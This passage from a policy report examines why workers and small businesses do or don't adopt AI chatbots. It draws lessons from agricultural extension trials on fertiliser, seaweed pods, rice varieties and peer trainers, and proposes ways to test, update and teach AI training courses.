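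"Not interested" is hard to interpret. It may mean that a person has no task a chatbot would help with, as in Suri's third group, or that nobody has shown them one. Pew also did not ask about price. Price is a small obstacle to trying a chatbot because there are free versions, but it may matter more to a small business that has to pay for a version with acceptable privacy terms. In a survey, that business would probably give privacy as its reason for not using a chatbot.

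Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees in February 2026, and Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports why people who had AI available at work did not use it. The most common reason, given by 46%, was that they preferred to keep working as they did. Of the same group, 43% cited privacy, security or compliance, 43% were ethically opposed to AI, and 39% did not believe it could help with their work. Some also feared being replaced or felt unprepared, according to Semafor's *Why your employees aren't using AI*.

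A tutorial on writing prompts addresses none of the four main reasons. A demonstration on the employee's own work might overcome the last one, but that reason may also be correct, since AI is less useful in some jobs than in others. Someone who objects to AI on ethical grounds may have thought about it carefully, and a public programme should not treat that person as a failure to be corrected.

Distrust of AI, like farmers' distrust of fertiliser in Uganda and Tanzania, may or may not be well founded. One lawyer told *Fortune* (2026) that she had tried AI for her own legal research, including tools built for lawyers, and found that it made things up. Only a new test on the same kind of work could show whether she should still avoid it, and her judgement may be right for case law but wrong for summarising a client's emails.

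Gallup also found that 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported the use of AI used it at least a few times a week, compared with 44% of other employees. The gap was similar for how well the tools fitted into existing systems, at 88% against 55%. In Denmark, Ipsos' *The uneven transition* (2026) reports that two in three employees used AI every day where a manager actively encouraged it, while three in five never used it where nobody encouraged it. These findings do not prove that encouragement causes use. Managers may encourage AI most in jobs where it is useful, and people who like AI may be more likely to say that it fits their work.

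### What happened when researchers told workers about the benefits

The study closest to the farm experiments is also Danish. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) invited 100,000 people in eleven occupations that AI was likely to affect, from teachers to software developers, to take a survey between November 2023 and January 2024. About 18,000 completed it. Statistics Denmark could link their answers to official job and earnings records, so the economists could check that the respondents resembled the people who had not replied.

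A year after ChatGPT's release, almost every respondent had heard of it, and 41% had used it for work. The share ranged from 65% among marketing professionals to 12% among financial advisers. Users tended to be younger and less experienced, and women were less likely to use it than men in the same occupation.

Most workers already thought ChatGPT was useful. On average, they thought it could halve the time an ordinary worker in their job needed for about 37% of the tasks. People who had never used it were nearly as optimistic about their own work as people who had. But when workers thought ChatGPT would halve their own time on a task, only about 23% planned to use it for that task in the next two weeks. Among those who had never tried it, the figure was 3.3%.

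The economists asked these workers what was stopping them. The most common answers were a need for training (42%) and employers' restrictions (36%). Fewer than 9% mentioned fear of losing their job or becoming dependent on the technology. The obstacles varied a lot between occupations. Among financial advisers who held back, 61% cited restrictions and 33% cited training. Among teachers, 5% cited restrictions and 66% cited training.

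Humlum and Vestergaard caution that the 42% may partly reflect reluctance to start, which would weaken the case for public courses. ChatGPT requires no special technical skill, and people who had already tried it were less likely to say they needed training. Some of the need does seem real, though. Even among people who had used ChatGPT and thought it would halve the time for a task, 13% said they needed training before using it at work. They probably didn't know how to fit it into their job.

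Humlum and Vestergaard also ran an experiment inside the survey. They showed about 6,000 randomly chosen workers whether experts thought ChatGPT could halve the time needed for each of six tasks from their own occupation. Each expert judgement appeared next to the worker's own guess and a short explanation. A control group of about the same size saw only a summary of their own guesses. Two weeks later, about 4,000 people from the two groups answered questions about what they had done since.

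The information narrowed the gap between workers' views and the experts' by about 15%, and more than half of that change was still there two weeks later. But the two groups used ChatGPT about equally over those two weeks, and the effect on what workers planned to do was small and not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that a campaign telling workers how much time AI saves would not have achieved much. It is weaker evidence that beliefs play no part, because the experiment changed them only a little. Based on how beliefs and plans were related among the workers overall, a change of that size would have raised planned use by less than three percentage points, even among workers who had underrated ChatGPT on all six tasks. The experiment could easily have missed an effect that small. It also doesn't show that training would have worked, since nobody received any. The workers learned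 that the tool was useful and could sign up for a sheet on how to use it.

By late 2024 the obstacles had changed. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in the same occupations and found that only about 6% faced an outright ban on chatbots, while 43% had employers who encouraged their use. The share who had used a chatbot at work depended heavily on what the employer did:

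| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Telling staff that they may and should use AI was associated with more use than training was, and it costs almost nothing. The comparison adjusts for workers' occupation, age, sex and experience, and the pattern held when the economists also adjusted for the firm's size, age and productivity. But employers chose their own policies, and some may have encouraged chatbots because their staff were already using them. Workers who got training or a company chatbot without encouragement also reported smaller benefits. Humlum and Vestergaard think that much of this training was meant to prevent misuse. The training could therefore count as a success for a programme that aims for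 safe use, but the survey did not measure mistakes.

The same paper offers a reason other than lack of knowledge for workers to hold back. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot users' pay had not risen relative to that of similar non-users, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. In Suri's terms, the employer may collect most of H while the worker puts in the effort to learn. Training reduces that effort but does not give the worker a share of the gain.

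### A worked diagnosis: small accounting firms

The 2023 Danish survey would give a state agency only a rough guide to helping accounting firms with fewer than ten staff. Accountants did not plan to use ChatGPT for 65% of the tasks they thought it would speed up greatly. In 58% of those cases they said they needed training, while 32% involved restrictions on use and 30% involved confidentiality. Respondents could give several reasons, so the figures do not show how many accountants lacked only training. The data are also three years old and include large firms.

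An adviser could learn more from short interviews with 100 local firms. It helps to ask first about what people have done, including which jobs take the most hours, whether anyone has tried AI on them, when, and what happened. The adviser can then ask the most important question, "If somebody here knew exactly how to do this tomorrow, would you do it?" If the answer is no, the adviser should ask why. The numbers below are invented.

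| What the firm says | Firms | Likely constraint | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We can't put client files into it." | 30 | No approved product | A vetted list of products and model wording for client consent |
| "Our accounting software already does this." | 15 | Low return | Nothing for now |
| "Not before the tax deadline." | 15 | Timing | A visit in the quiet months, with the tool set up before the adviser leaves |
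| "We tried it and it got a tax rule wrong." | 10 | Weak product, or an old trial | A repeat of the same test on a current product |
| "If it makes a mistake, we pay for it." | 10 | Risk | Clear guidance from insurers and the professional body |
| "We'd like to, but we don't know where to start." | 20 | Knowledge | Training |

Only the last 20 firms are asking for a course, and the adviser should ask them the question about tomorrow too. Suppose six say that their biggest client's contract forbids AI. Training alone might then be enough for the other 14. If the agency ran a course for all 100 firms, most of the people attending would go back to an office where nothing else had changed.

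Some of the other firms will want training later. A firm that cannot use client files has little reason to learn how to analyse them with AI, but once it has an approved product, its staff may not know how to check the output. If the training came before the product, staff would forget much of it by the time they could use it. The firms waiting for the tax deadline to pass are more like the Kenyan farmers. They may mean to start and never get round to it, so a fixed appointment in a slack month is more useful to them than an open invitation.

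The adviser can check the diagnosis on the 14 firms before the agency pays for anything larger. The adviser could spend one afternoon at each firm working with staff on a real job, such as letters asking clients for missing receipts, and return two months later. If the staff are still using AI and have moved on to jobs the adviser never showed them, they probably did lack knowledge. If they stopped after the adviser left, as the Kenyan farmers did when the free delivery ended, the adviser should find out what got in the way before offering another lesson.

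## Choosing what to teach and keeping it correct

A course that teaches the wrong thing can harm even the accounting firms that lack only knowledge. Extension services have made this mistake, usually by passing on advice that nobody had tested on ordinary farms.

### Official advice that lost money

Kenya's agriculture ministry advised maize farmers to plant hybrid seed and use generous amounts of fertiliser, because this raised harvests greatly on experimental farms. In *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?*, Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2008) tested whether following this advice was profitable on real farms. From July 2000 they ran six trials over three years in Busia, a poor district in western Kenya, with farmers picked at random from lists of school parents. On each farm, field officers marked out small adjacent plots and randomly assigned seed and fertiliser to them, leaving one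 plot with ordinary seed and no fertiliser. A charity paid for the supplies, and its staff helped to apply them and weighed the maize. Farmers did not spend more time weeding the treated plots, so the supplies were almost the only extra cost.

According to J-PAL's *Rates of Return to Fertilizer*, the ministry's full package was hybrid seed, a teaspoon of one fertiliser per plant at planting and a teaspoon of a second fertiliser two months later. The other plots got ordinary seed and only the second fertiliser, in varying doses.

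| Treatment | Plots | Average rise in harvest | Average return over the season | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ teaspoon | 112 | 28% | 5% | −28% |
| ½ teaspoon | 202 | 48% | 36% | 24% |
| 1 teaspoon | 274 | 63% | −11% | −17% |
| Full official package | 85 | 91% | −39% | −49% |

The package produced the biggest harvest and the biggest loss. The return here is the value of the extra maize minus the cost of the supplies, divided by that cost. (The formula printed in the paper seems to subtract the cost twice, but this version roughly reproduces the gain in shillings that the economists report.)

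The average farm in the area had 0.93 acres of maize, worth about 8,000 Kenyan shillings without fertiliser. Half a teaspoon of fertiliser per plant raised the harvest by 48%, or about 3,800 shillings. The return was 36%, so the fertiliser cost about 2,800 shillings and the farmer gained about 1,000. The economists estimated the gain at 1,100, more than a month's farm wages.

Doubling the dose costs another 2,800 shillings but adds only about 1,200 shillings' worth of maize. That loss of about 1,600 shillings is more than the profit from the first half-teaspoon. With the full package, the farmer would spend about 11,900 shillings to grow 7,200 shillings' worth of extra maize.

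The loss on the package is fairly certain, although farmers with better land or other supplies might have profited from it. The result for the quarter-teaspoon is too imprecise to show that it was worse than the half-teaspoon. All the returns assume that the family kept the extra maize until prices peaked before the next harvest. Kenyan farmers' reluctance to buy fertiliser was so puzzling because of its return of about 70% a year, but that figure is the 36% expressed as an annual rate, so it applies only to the half-teaspoon. Farmers who followed the official advice, lost money and gave up on fertiliser would have been reacting sensibly to what they saw.

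The ministry's evidence was about harvests, but farmers had to live on what was left after paying for supplies. An AI trainer makes the same mistake by counting the minutes a chatbot saves on a first draft but not the time spent checking and correcting it. A vendor's demonstration has the other weakness of an experimental farm, because an expert chooses the example and runs the tool.

### Why experienced people miss what matters

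People can also go wrong for years without any bad advice. In the Indonesian district of Nusa Penida, farmers grow seaweed by tying cuttings, called pods, to lines in shallow water, and they harvest it about every five weeks. For *Learning Through Noticing* (2014), Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein surveyed 489 of these farmers, who had grown seaweed for 18 years on average. Nearly all could say how far apart they set their lines, but 86% could not say how big their pods were.

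The economists explain this with a model in which paying attention takes effort. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that pod size is worth 1,000 rupiah a season. Tracking it then seems to be worth 10 rupiah, and the farmer will not bother if avoiding the effort is worth more than that. If pod size does matter, the farmer loses 1,000 rupiah every season and never finds out, because nobody recorded which pods grew well. More experience doesn't help, since the farmer keeps ignoring pod size.

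To test the model, Hanna and colleagues ran trials on 117 farmers' own plots. Some farmers cut pods as usual, and staff sorted them into small, medium and large before planting. Others planted a wider range of sizes. The economists predicted that the median farmer would earn 7% more by planting only the best of the sizes already in use, and 38% more by planting only the best of the wider range. They did not measure actual income, and they assumed that seaweed prices would not fall if everyone grew more. Most farmers already used the better of the two pod spacings in the trial, which fits the model because they had been paying attention to spacing.

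The farmers had watched or helped with the planting and weighing, but afterwards their pods were no closer to the best size than those of a comparison group. Staff then gave each farmer a simple table of results from his or her own plot, showing which size had earned the most. Two months later, the share of farmers who said they had changed their methods had risen by about 16 percentage points relative to the comparison group (115 farmers, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Information Provision on Farmer Decision Making in Indonesia*). The trial farmers' pods were about 7 grams (roughly 7%) heavier, though this result is statistically weak. Every farmer in the trial got the table, so some of the change may have been a delayed response to the trial itself.

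Before the trial, about 10% of the farmers said they would change their methods on the advice of the government or a charity, while about 40% said they would if they saw results from other plots.

Software developers have misjudged AI in a similar way. In 2025 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. In a follow-up with later tools, the developers who returned were probably faster with AI. METR thought its new estimate of the speedup was too low, because many developers kept tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI out of the study. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to how useful AI is now, but it is still a reason not to judge a tool by how fast the work feels.

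A trainer could deal with this by asking people to note, for two weeks, how long each job took and what they had to correct. The trainer would then give them a one-page summary of their notes, as the staff in Nusa Penida did.

### Tailored advice and simple rules

When an official dose is wrong for many farms, as it was in Kenya, one remedy is to test each farm's soil and work out a dose for it. Corral, Giné and colleagues (2020) tried this with maize farmers in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala in *Autonomy and Specificity in Agricultural Technology Adoption*. The study included 678 farmers, according to J-PAL's *Encouraging Technology Adoption in Agriculture through Recommendations and In-Kind Transfers*. Some got advice based on their own plot, and others got advice based on the average for a cluster of nearby farms. Both groups also received visits from advisers and a grant of about $150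 that they had to spend on the recommended supplies.

Almost nine-tenths of the variation in soil nitrogen was between plots in the same cluster, so averaging hid most of it. Yet farmers with plot-specific advice were no more likely to adopt the new practices than those with averaged advice, and their harvests and profits were no better. One explanation is that many farmers were making the same mistakes. On average they used 77% more urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, than the advisers recommended, and only 28% of the recommended potassium, so even rough advice would have correctly told most of them to use less urea and more potassium.

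The comparison is not quite fair to the tailored advice, because it cost more to follow. If one plot lacks 20 kilograms of a nutrient and the next has 20 too many, nobody needs to buy any based on the average, but the first farmer needs to buy 20 kilograms under plot-specific advice. Some farmers may have rejected the tailored advice because of the expense.

Another group in the trial got the average advice and could spend the grant on any farm supplies they liked. They followed the advice as closely as the others at first, and two years later they were using more of the new practices than farmers with the restricted grant. They also remembered the advice better. *Autonomy and Technology Adoption* (Bushong, Corral and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the paper, reports that farmers with either kind of grant cut their overuse of fertiliser by two-thirds. An AI trainer could similarly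 let people choose which of their own tasks to practise on.

Tailored advice has worked elsewhere. Arouna, Michler and colleagues (2021) found in *One Size Fits All?* that Nigerian rice farmers who got personal advice through an app raised their yields by 7% and their profits by 10%, without using more fertiliser overall. A trial in Ethiopia, *Site specific agronomic information and technology adoption* (2022), also found that targeted advice raised productivity and profits. Personal advice can therefore improve on what farmers had before, but neither trial compared it with a good simple rule.

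Two trials in Bangladesh come closer to that comparison. In *Information and Behavior*, Beg, Islam and Rahman (2023) gave rice farmers cards with the right amounts of five fertilisers for each of four rice varieties, twenty numbers in all. Some cards used a soil test of the farmer's own plot and others used the official figures for the area. Neither type of card changed the amounts farmers used by much, except for a phosphate fertiliser that most had been overusing. Some farmers responded by giving it up completely, although every area card recommended a small amount.

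Harvests fell by 4% among farmers with the area cards. Beg and colleagues attribute this to farmers giving up phosphate, but that can't be the whole explanation. Only a few farmers in a hundred gave it up because of the cards, so each would have had to lose most of a harvest to lower the average that much. Their decision is still a useful warning that people may hear "use less" as "stop".

The other trial, Islam and Beg (2021), in *Rule-of-Thumb Instructions to Improve Fertilizer Management*, dealt only with urea. Trainers gave farmers a plastic strip with four shades of green and a few instructions:

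- Do not apply urea in the first 21 days after planting.
- Then hold a leaf against the strip. If the leaf is pale, apply 9 kilograms for each third of an acre and check again in ten days.
- If the leaf is dark, wait and check again in five days.
- Stop when the rice flowers.

J-PAL's *Reducing Imbalanced Fertilizer Use Through Rule-Of-Thumb Instructions in Bangladesh* describes a trial of 1,440 households, half of which got training and a strip priced at about $1. The trained farmers used about 8% less urea, and their harvests did not fall and may have risen. But only 15.9% of them followed the advice to wait the full 21 days, compared with 11.9% of the untrained farmers.

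The comparison favours the simple rule, although the trials covered different fertilisers in different years, and nobody tested why the cards failed. The strip also gives tailored advice, because farmers use it to read the needs of their own plants. Its advantage is that they need to remember only a few steps and can see the answer on the leaf.

Something similar has worked for small businesses. In the Dominican Republic, Alejandro Drexler, Greg Fischer and Antoinette Schoar (2014) taught some owners standard accounting and others simple rules, such as keeping business and household cash separate. The simple rules improved the owners' financial records, while the accounting course had no clear effect.

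### How AI lessons go out of date

The strip paid for itself only because it lasted more than one season. Islam and Beg cautiously estimate that each dollar spent on the programme saved $1.80 in urea over two seasons and $2.80 over three. Many AI lessons stay useful for less than a year.

The best-known advice about prompts, the instructions people type into a chatbot, was to add the words "Let's think step by step". In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that this raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%. Newer models work through a problem before answering, without being told to. In 2025 researchers at the Wharton School found that asking such models to think step by step brought little or no gain in accuracy and made them 20% to 80% slower. The advice was once excellent, but following it now mostly wastes time.

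Lists of tasks that AI does badly also go out of date. In September 2025 OpenAI asked experienced professionals to compare AI work with human work on tasks from 44 occupations, without telling them which was which. They rated the best model's work at least as good as the human's in just under half of the comparisons, with large differences between occupations. By December the figure for OpenAI's newest model was 71%. The tasks were well defined and came with all the necessary files, so they were easier than most real jobs. Even so, a course written in September that listed tasks to keep away from AI would have needed revising by the new year.

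Participants in SeedAI's workshop said that revising courses every two to four years is too slow for AI. They proposed short units that a college can replace or retire separately, with graduate students and industry advisers helping to keep them current. Revision would then take less work, but someone would still have to notice when a unit is wrong.

Teaching more lasting skills would also help. In the Labor Department's framework, for example, skill at directing AI will probably become outdated sooner than skill at evaluating its output. Three habits seem likely to outlast any particular product. The first is testing a tool on past work before trusting it with new work. A bookkeeper could give it twenty old jobs, with the clients' names removed, and compare its answers with the finished files, keeping in mind that some of the differences will come from the bookkeeper's own mistakes.

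However, an error-free trial of twenty jobs is weaker evidence than it seems, because a tool that gets one job in twenty wrong still has a 36% chance of completing all twenty correctly (0.95²⁰). If fifty firms each tried twenty jobs of the same kind and pooled the results, they could expect about fifty errors at that error rate, enough to see what sort of mistakes the tool makes. A public programme is well placed to organise such a trial.

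The second habit is to check every answer without relying on the tool, such as by adding up the column again or looking up the tax rule on the government's website. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure doesn't count. The third is to keep a short, dated list of tasks where the tool has failed and to try them again after each major update, much as a farmer checks the leaves again in ten days.

There is little direct evidence on how long people keep up these habits, so the case for teaching them rests on reasoning and the farm trials. A course that taught only habits could also be dull and abstract, as SeedAI's participants said much AI training already is. Beginners need something that works today, so a sensible course would teach the habits using a current product and date every instruction specific to that product.

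### Errors in AI advice to farmers

A 2023 study in *Nature Food* tested ChatGPT's advice for cassava farmers in Nigeria. Koo, who co-wrote the study, describes the answers on weed control as "not technically inaccurate, but not particularly helpful" in *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?* Some were too general and ignored the crop's stage of growth. Others recommended materials that a poor farmer might not be able to afford, much the same fault as in Kenya's official package.

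Today's models are far stronger than those in that test, but later tests found a similar gap between knowing the facts and advising a particular farm. In 2023, Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4 answered 93% of the questions correctly on an exam for American crop advisers. In 2025, Hossein Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues published 100 open-ended questions where the right answer depended on local climate, soil and costs, and the best model they tried got 36% right. Another 2025 benchmark, AgroBench, used photographs, and most of the open models in it did little better than chance at identifying weeds, so a farmer could have received sound advice about the wrong plant. The scores are surely higher now, so an extension service choosing a chatbot should rerun such tests with local questions instead of relying on published figures.

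One common safeguard is to have the chatbot draw on approved material. American extension workers have built ExtensionBot on more than 360,000 extension publications, according to SeedAI. This should reduce invented answers, but it can't correct mistakes in the publications. A chatbot that accurately repeated the Kenyan ministry's guidance in 2000 would have recommended a package that lost the average farmer 39%.

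### A procedure for reviewing the curriculum

A state hub could test its AI lessons roughly as the economists tested fertiliser in Busia. For each recommendation, such as "use AI to draft reminders to clients", it would need a reviewer who did not write the lesson and does not work for the vendor, and about 30 paid testers typical of the people the course is for. Enthusiasts would make poor testers because they would get better results than most of the audience.

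Each tester brings ten real jobs, and a coin toss decides which to do with the recommended method and which in the usual way. The tester records the total time, including checking. Someone who does not know which method the tester used then marks the errors. The recommendation stays in the course if the median tester saves time and the number of serious errors does not rise. The test uses the median because a few large gains can raise the average even when most people lose. In Busia, the quarter-teaspoon had an average return of 5%, but the median return was a loss of 28%.

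At half an hour per job and $40 an hour, 300 jobs would cost about $6,000, plus the cost of marking. Testing 20 recommendations every quarter would therefore cost $480,000 a year, nearly half of a TechAccess hub's annual grant. The hubs could share the work. If 56 hubs each tested two recommendations per quarter, they would cover 112. They would need to repeat a few tests in different states to check that the results hold there too.

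| Content | When to test again | When to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and steps for a named product | Every three months and after a major update | New users can't follow the steps, or a plain request works as well |
| Tasks that the course says AI does well | Every three months and after a major update | The median tester no longer saves time, or serious errors increase |
| Tasks that the course says AI does badly | Every three months and after a major update | Testers get reliable results over several hundred jobs |
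| Habits, such as testing on past work | Once a year | People who took the course do not keep the habit, or catch no more errors than others |

A serious error that could harm a client or patient should be enough to suspend a lesson without waiting for the next test. Every lesson should also have an expiry date, after which it comes off the website unless somebody has tested it again. Otherwise, the lessons that nobody has time to check will stay up the longest.

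The hub also has to tell people who have already taken the lesson, so it must keep their contact details and have permission to use them. The notice should say what to do instead. "The tax lesson is out of date" might lead some people to stop using AI for tax at all, as some farmers in Bangladesh stopped using phosphate when the advice on the card was to use less. A better notice would be "Keep using it to draft letters about tax, but look up every rate yourself until we have tested it again."

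## Choosing who does the teaching

The success of even a well-tested lesson depends on who teaches it. Extension services have taught through government officers, admired farmers, ordinary neighbours and field demonstrations. The Training and Visit system relied on contact farmers, but for decades nobody properly compared them with the alternatives.

### Officers, lead farmers and ordinary peers

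Malawi had reason to look for teachers other than extension officers. In 2009 more than half of its officer posts were vacant, and each officer in the area of one trial was responsible for about 2,450 households. In that trial, reported in *Social Learning and Communication* (2014), BenYishay and Mobarak worked with the agriculture ministry to compare three kinds of teacher in 168 villages. In dry districts they promoted pit planting, which means sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water instead of along ridges. In wetter districts they promoted making compost from what is left after the maize harvest.

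Lack of knowledge seemed to be the obstacle to pit planting. Only 12% of farmers in the comparison villages had heard of it, and 85% of those who didn't use it gave lack of information as the main reason.

Villages were randomly assigned different kinds of teacher. In some, the government officer taught alone. In others, the officer trained one lead farmer, a literate early adopter whom the community saw as a leader. In the rest, the officer trained five peer farmers, whom villagers had nominated as ordinary people willing to try something new. Another 48 villages got no programme.

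In half of the villages with each kind of teacher, the teachers could also earn a small reward, worth a total of about $80 per village. An officer could win a bicycle, a lead farmer a large bag of fertiliser, and each peer farmer a package of legume seed. In the first year, they earned it only if other villagers' average score on a test about the technique rose by 20 percentage points. In the second year, the share using the technique had to rise by 20 points.

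Without the reward, the peer farmers barely learned the technique, so they had little to pass on. With it, they scored about twice as high as similar untrained farmers, and more than twice as many villagers said that the peers had held a training session or demonstration. After two years, use of the techniques had risen most in the villages with rewarded peers.

| Teacher, with a reward | Extra farmers using pit planting | Extra farmers making compost |
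|---|---|---|
| Government officer | 5.5 points | 19.0 points |
| One lead farmer | 6.3 points | 14.4 points |
| Five peer farmers | 10.2 points | 26.1 points |

The increase is relative to villages with no programme, where about 1% of farmers used pit planting. Without rewards, no kind of teacher raised the use of pit planting by more than about two percentage points, and none made a clear difference to composting. J-PAL's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi* gives different estimates for the same trial, with gains of 14 and 39 points for the rewarded peers. The peers had the largest gains in both sets of estimates, but the officers and lead farmers swap places on composting, so the ranking of those two is not reliable.

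The effect on harvests is less certain than the effect on adoption. In the pit-planting districts, villages with rewarded peers harvested 18% more maize per hectare than villages with unrewarded ones, or 11% more after allowing for earlier harvests. But the reward led only about one farmer in ten to take up the technique, so even an 11% gain would mean that pit planting more than doubled those farmers' harvests. That is hard to believe, because a later trial in Malawi found a gain of 44%, which would raise the village average by only 4% or 5% if one farmer in ten adopted. Composting spread further than pit planting but brought no clear gain in harvests.

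BenYishay and Mobarak estimated that the programme cost $17 per household, including data collection, and brought in $77 of extra maize in the first year. The $77 depends on the 18% gain. With a 4.5% gain it would be about $20, and the programme would only just break even in its first year, though farmers who kept digging pits would continue to benefit. The programme cost $167 for each extra household that used pit planting and $65 for each extra household that used compost.

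### Why people listened to farmers like themselves

Villagers were more likely to be related to the lead farmers than to the peers, talked to the lead farmers more often, and rated them as more trustworthy and better at farming. But the peers' farms were more like everyone else's. About 43% of villagers thought that a typical peer's farm was similar in size to their own, compared with 34% for the lead farmer. Among the rewarded peers, those whose land was most like their neighbours' persuaded far more of them. Having more relatives in the village did not help, and peers who had talked with their neighbours most often before the trial did slightly worse.

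BenYishay and Mobarak explain this with a model in which a lesson is less informative the more the teacher's circumstances differ from the pupil's. The pupil's remaining uncertainty about how to make the new technique work is

V = 1 / (1/σ² + ρ²/d²)

where σ² is the uncertainty before the lesson, ρ is the effort the teacher puts in, and d is the difference between the two farms. The pupil expects to earn 1 − V from the new technique and switches if that is more than the old one earns.

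Suppose the old technique earns 0.6 and σ² is 0.5. Without a lesson, the pupil expects only 0.5 from the new technique and ignores it. A lesson with an effort of 1, from a teacher at a distance of 1, lowers V to 0.33, so the pupil expects 0.67 and switches. From a teacher at a distance of 2, the same lesson lowers V only to 0.44, so the pupil expects 0.56 and doesn't switch. The more distant teacher would have to work twice as hard to get the same result. The model is also consistent with the reward moving the peers most, since they needed the least effort to earn it.

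The trial compared five peers with one lead farmer, so the peers may have done better because there were more of them, not because they were similar to the farmers they taught. To separate the two explanations, BenYishay and Mobarak compared large villages with peers to small villages with a lead farmer, which had about the same number of teachers per household. The rewarded peers were still 23 points ahead. Peers also persuaded more people when they used the technique on their own land, but a lead farmer's own use made no clear difference. An ordinary farmer's field was probably better evidence of what other ordinary farmers could expect.

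Villagers rated the rewarded peers as more honest and knowledgeable than the unrewarded ones, even though the reward could have raised suspicion. The reward came from a ministry project, and villagers might have reacted differently to a seller's commission.

Similarity can also work against a teacher if pupils have a low opinion of people like the teacher. In a study of 4,000 Malawian farmers, Kondylis and Mobarak found that farmers thought women who taught farming techniques were less able than men, and paid less attention to them. In Mozambique, by contrast, early results in *Seeing is Believing?* showed that women adopted 10% more land-management techniques when their village had a female contact farmer.

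### When one convinced neighbour is not enough

A teacher who adopts a technique may still fail to spread it. *Seeing is believing?* (Kondylis, Mueller and Zhu, 2017) studied Mozambican villages that already had contact farmers. In some villages, the contact farmers also attended a three-day central course on a new technique. Many more of these contact farmers adopted it, but other farmers' behaviour hardly changed. An earlier version of the study found one exception, in that other men copied the technique they thought would save them work.

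*Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) reports a second Malawian trial, this one on which farmers to train. Extension officers trained two seed farmers in each of 200 villages, again in pit planting. Seed farmers are the ones a programme trains first in the hope that others will learn from them. To map each village's contacts, the economists asked people in more than 80% of households whom they consulted about farming.

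In a quarter of the villages, the officers picked the seed farmers as they normally would. In another quarter, the economists picked two well-connected farmers with many contacts in common. In the third group, they picked one well-connected farmer and one nearer the edge of the network. In the last group, they chose farmers using only the locations of people's homes, a cheap substitute for the map.

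| Seed farmers | Villages where anyone else adopted, year 2 | Year 3 | Other farmers using pits, year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's choice | 42% | 54% | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| Two well-connected farmers | 67% | 85% | 7.4% | 11.1% |
| One well connected, one less so | 58% | 73% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Chosen by location | 53% | 73% | 7.6% | 8.8% |

The figures for year 3 cover only 141 villages, and the gaps in the last column could be due to chance. The more striking result, in the first row, is that three years after the training, diffusion had not started in about 45% of the villages where officers chose the seed farmers as usual.

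Some of those villages probably had a few adopters the survey missed. It covered a random 24 households per village, plus the seed farmers and others the economists might have chosen. In a village of 100 households with three adopters, a random 24 would miss all three 43% of the time. But the survey used the same method in every group, so missed adopters do not explain why villages with two well-connected seed farmers did better.

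Beaman and colleagues think many farmers need to hear from more than one informed contact before they adopt a technique. Learning it takes time, asking about it can be embarrassing, and one neighbour's good harvest may be luck. A farmer with a single informed contact may therefore decide it is not worth finding out more. If most farmers are like this, a technique can die out even in a village where everyone is connected to everyone else through a few acquaintances.

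Suppose a village has 200 people, each with ten contacts, and two seed farmers are picked at random. The chance that any particular villager knows both is about (10/199)², or 0.25%. With 198 other villagers, the two farmers would share about 0.5 contacts on average. In about six out of ten such villages they would share none, so if everyone needs two informed contacts before adopting, nobody else would ever adopt.

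Now suppose both seed farmers come from one group of 20 people whose contacts are all within the group. The chance that another member knows both is about (10/19)², or 28%, so about five of the other 18 would know both. Once those five have learned the technique, seven people in the group know it, and nearly all the others have at least two of those seven as contacts. The whole group could learn within two rounds, but the technique would not spread beyond it.

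The better pair depends on how many informed contacts people need. If one is enough, the random pair is better, because it reaches about 19 people directly, while the pair from the same group reaches about 14.

The farmers' reports partly support the idea that they need links to more than one seed farmer. In the first year, people with links to both seed farmers were 8 percentage points more likely to have heard of pit planting than people with no link to either, and about twice as likely to know how to do it. People with one link hardly differed from those with none. In the second year, two links raised adoption by 3.9 percentage points and one link by 1.2, but the difference between one link and two could be chance, and it had disappeared by the third year. Beaman and colleagues acknowledge that well-connected seed farmers could also have helped for other reasons.

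Mapping who talks to whom across a whole village is too expensive for routine use. Choosing trainees by location worked less well, partly because people who live close to many others tend to have little land. A cheaper method is for an officer to ask a few randomly chosen farmers whom they talk to about farming, interview some of the people they name, and train the best-connected. In computer simulations, about seven interviews per village produced 84% to 90% of the gains from a full map.

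### Letting people see for themselves

A programme can also bring people together to see a new technology in use. For *Enhancing the diffusion of information about agricultural technology* (2017), Emerick, de Janvry and colleagues gave a new variety of rice to some farmers in each of 100 Indian villages. In half of the villages, chosen at random, they held a field day where someone explained the variety, farmers who had grown it described how it had done, and everyone walked to the field to look. The next year, about 40% more farmers adopted the variety in those villages than in the others.

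The variety, Swarna-Sub1, survives floods that kill ordinary rice. J-PAL reports that nearly 80% of households already knew about it, yet only two of the farmers surveyed at the start had ever grown it. The field days therefore did more than make farmers aware of the seed.

Emerick and Dar (2020) found that field days helped poorer farmers most and were worth their cost. Letting a village meeting choose the first growers made no difference to later adoption. That is a reason not to spend too much on selection, though it does not contradict the Malawian result, since a meeting may not choose the best-connected people. ATAI's *Resilient Rice* (2025) reports that informing seed dealers and spreading the news through farmers' networks also raised adoption of the variety. The dealers had an interest in selling the seed, but in this case it was good.

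### Who could teach people to use AI

The closest equivalent of a Malawian peer farmer is a colleague with the same job, software and rules about client data. Some firms call such a person an AI champion. Employers are likely to pick the office enthusiast for this role, who is more like a lead farmer. A bookkeeper of average skill who has used AI on ordinary invoices for two months may be better at persuading other bookkeepers, because they can imagine getting the same results.

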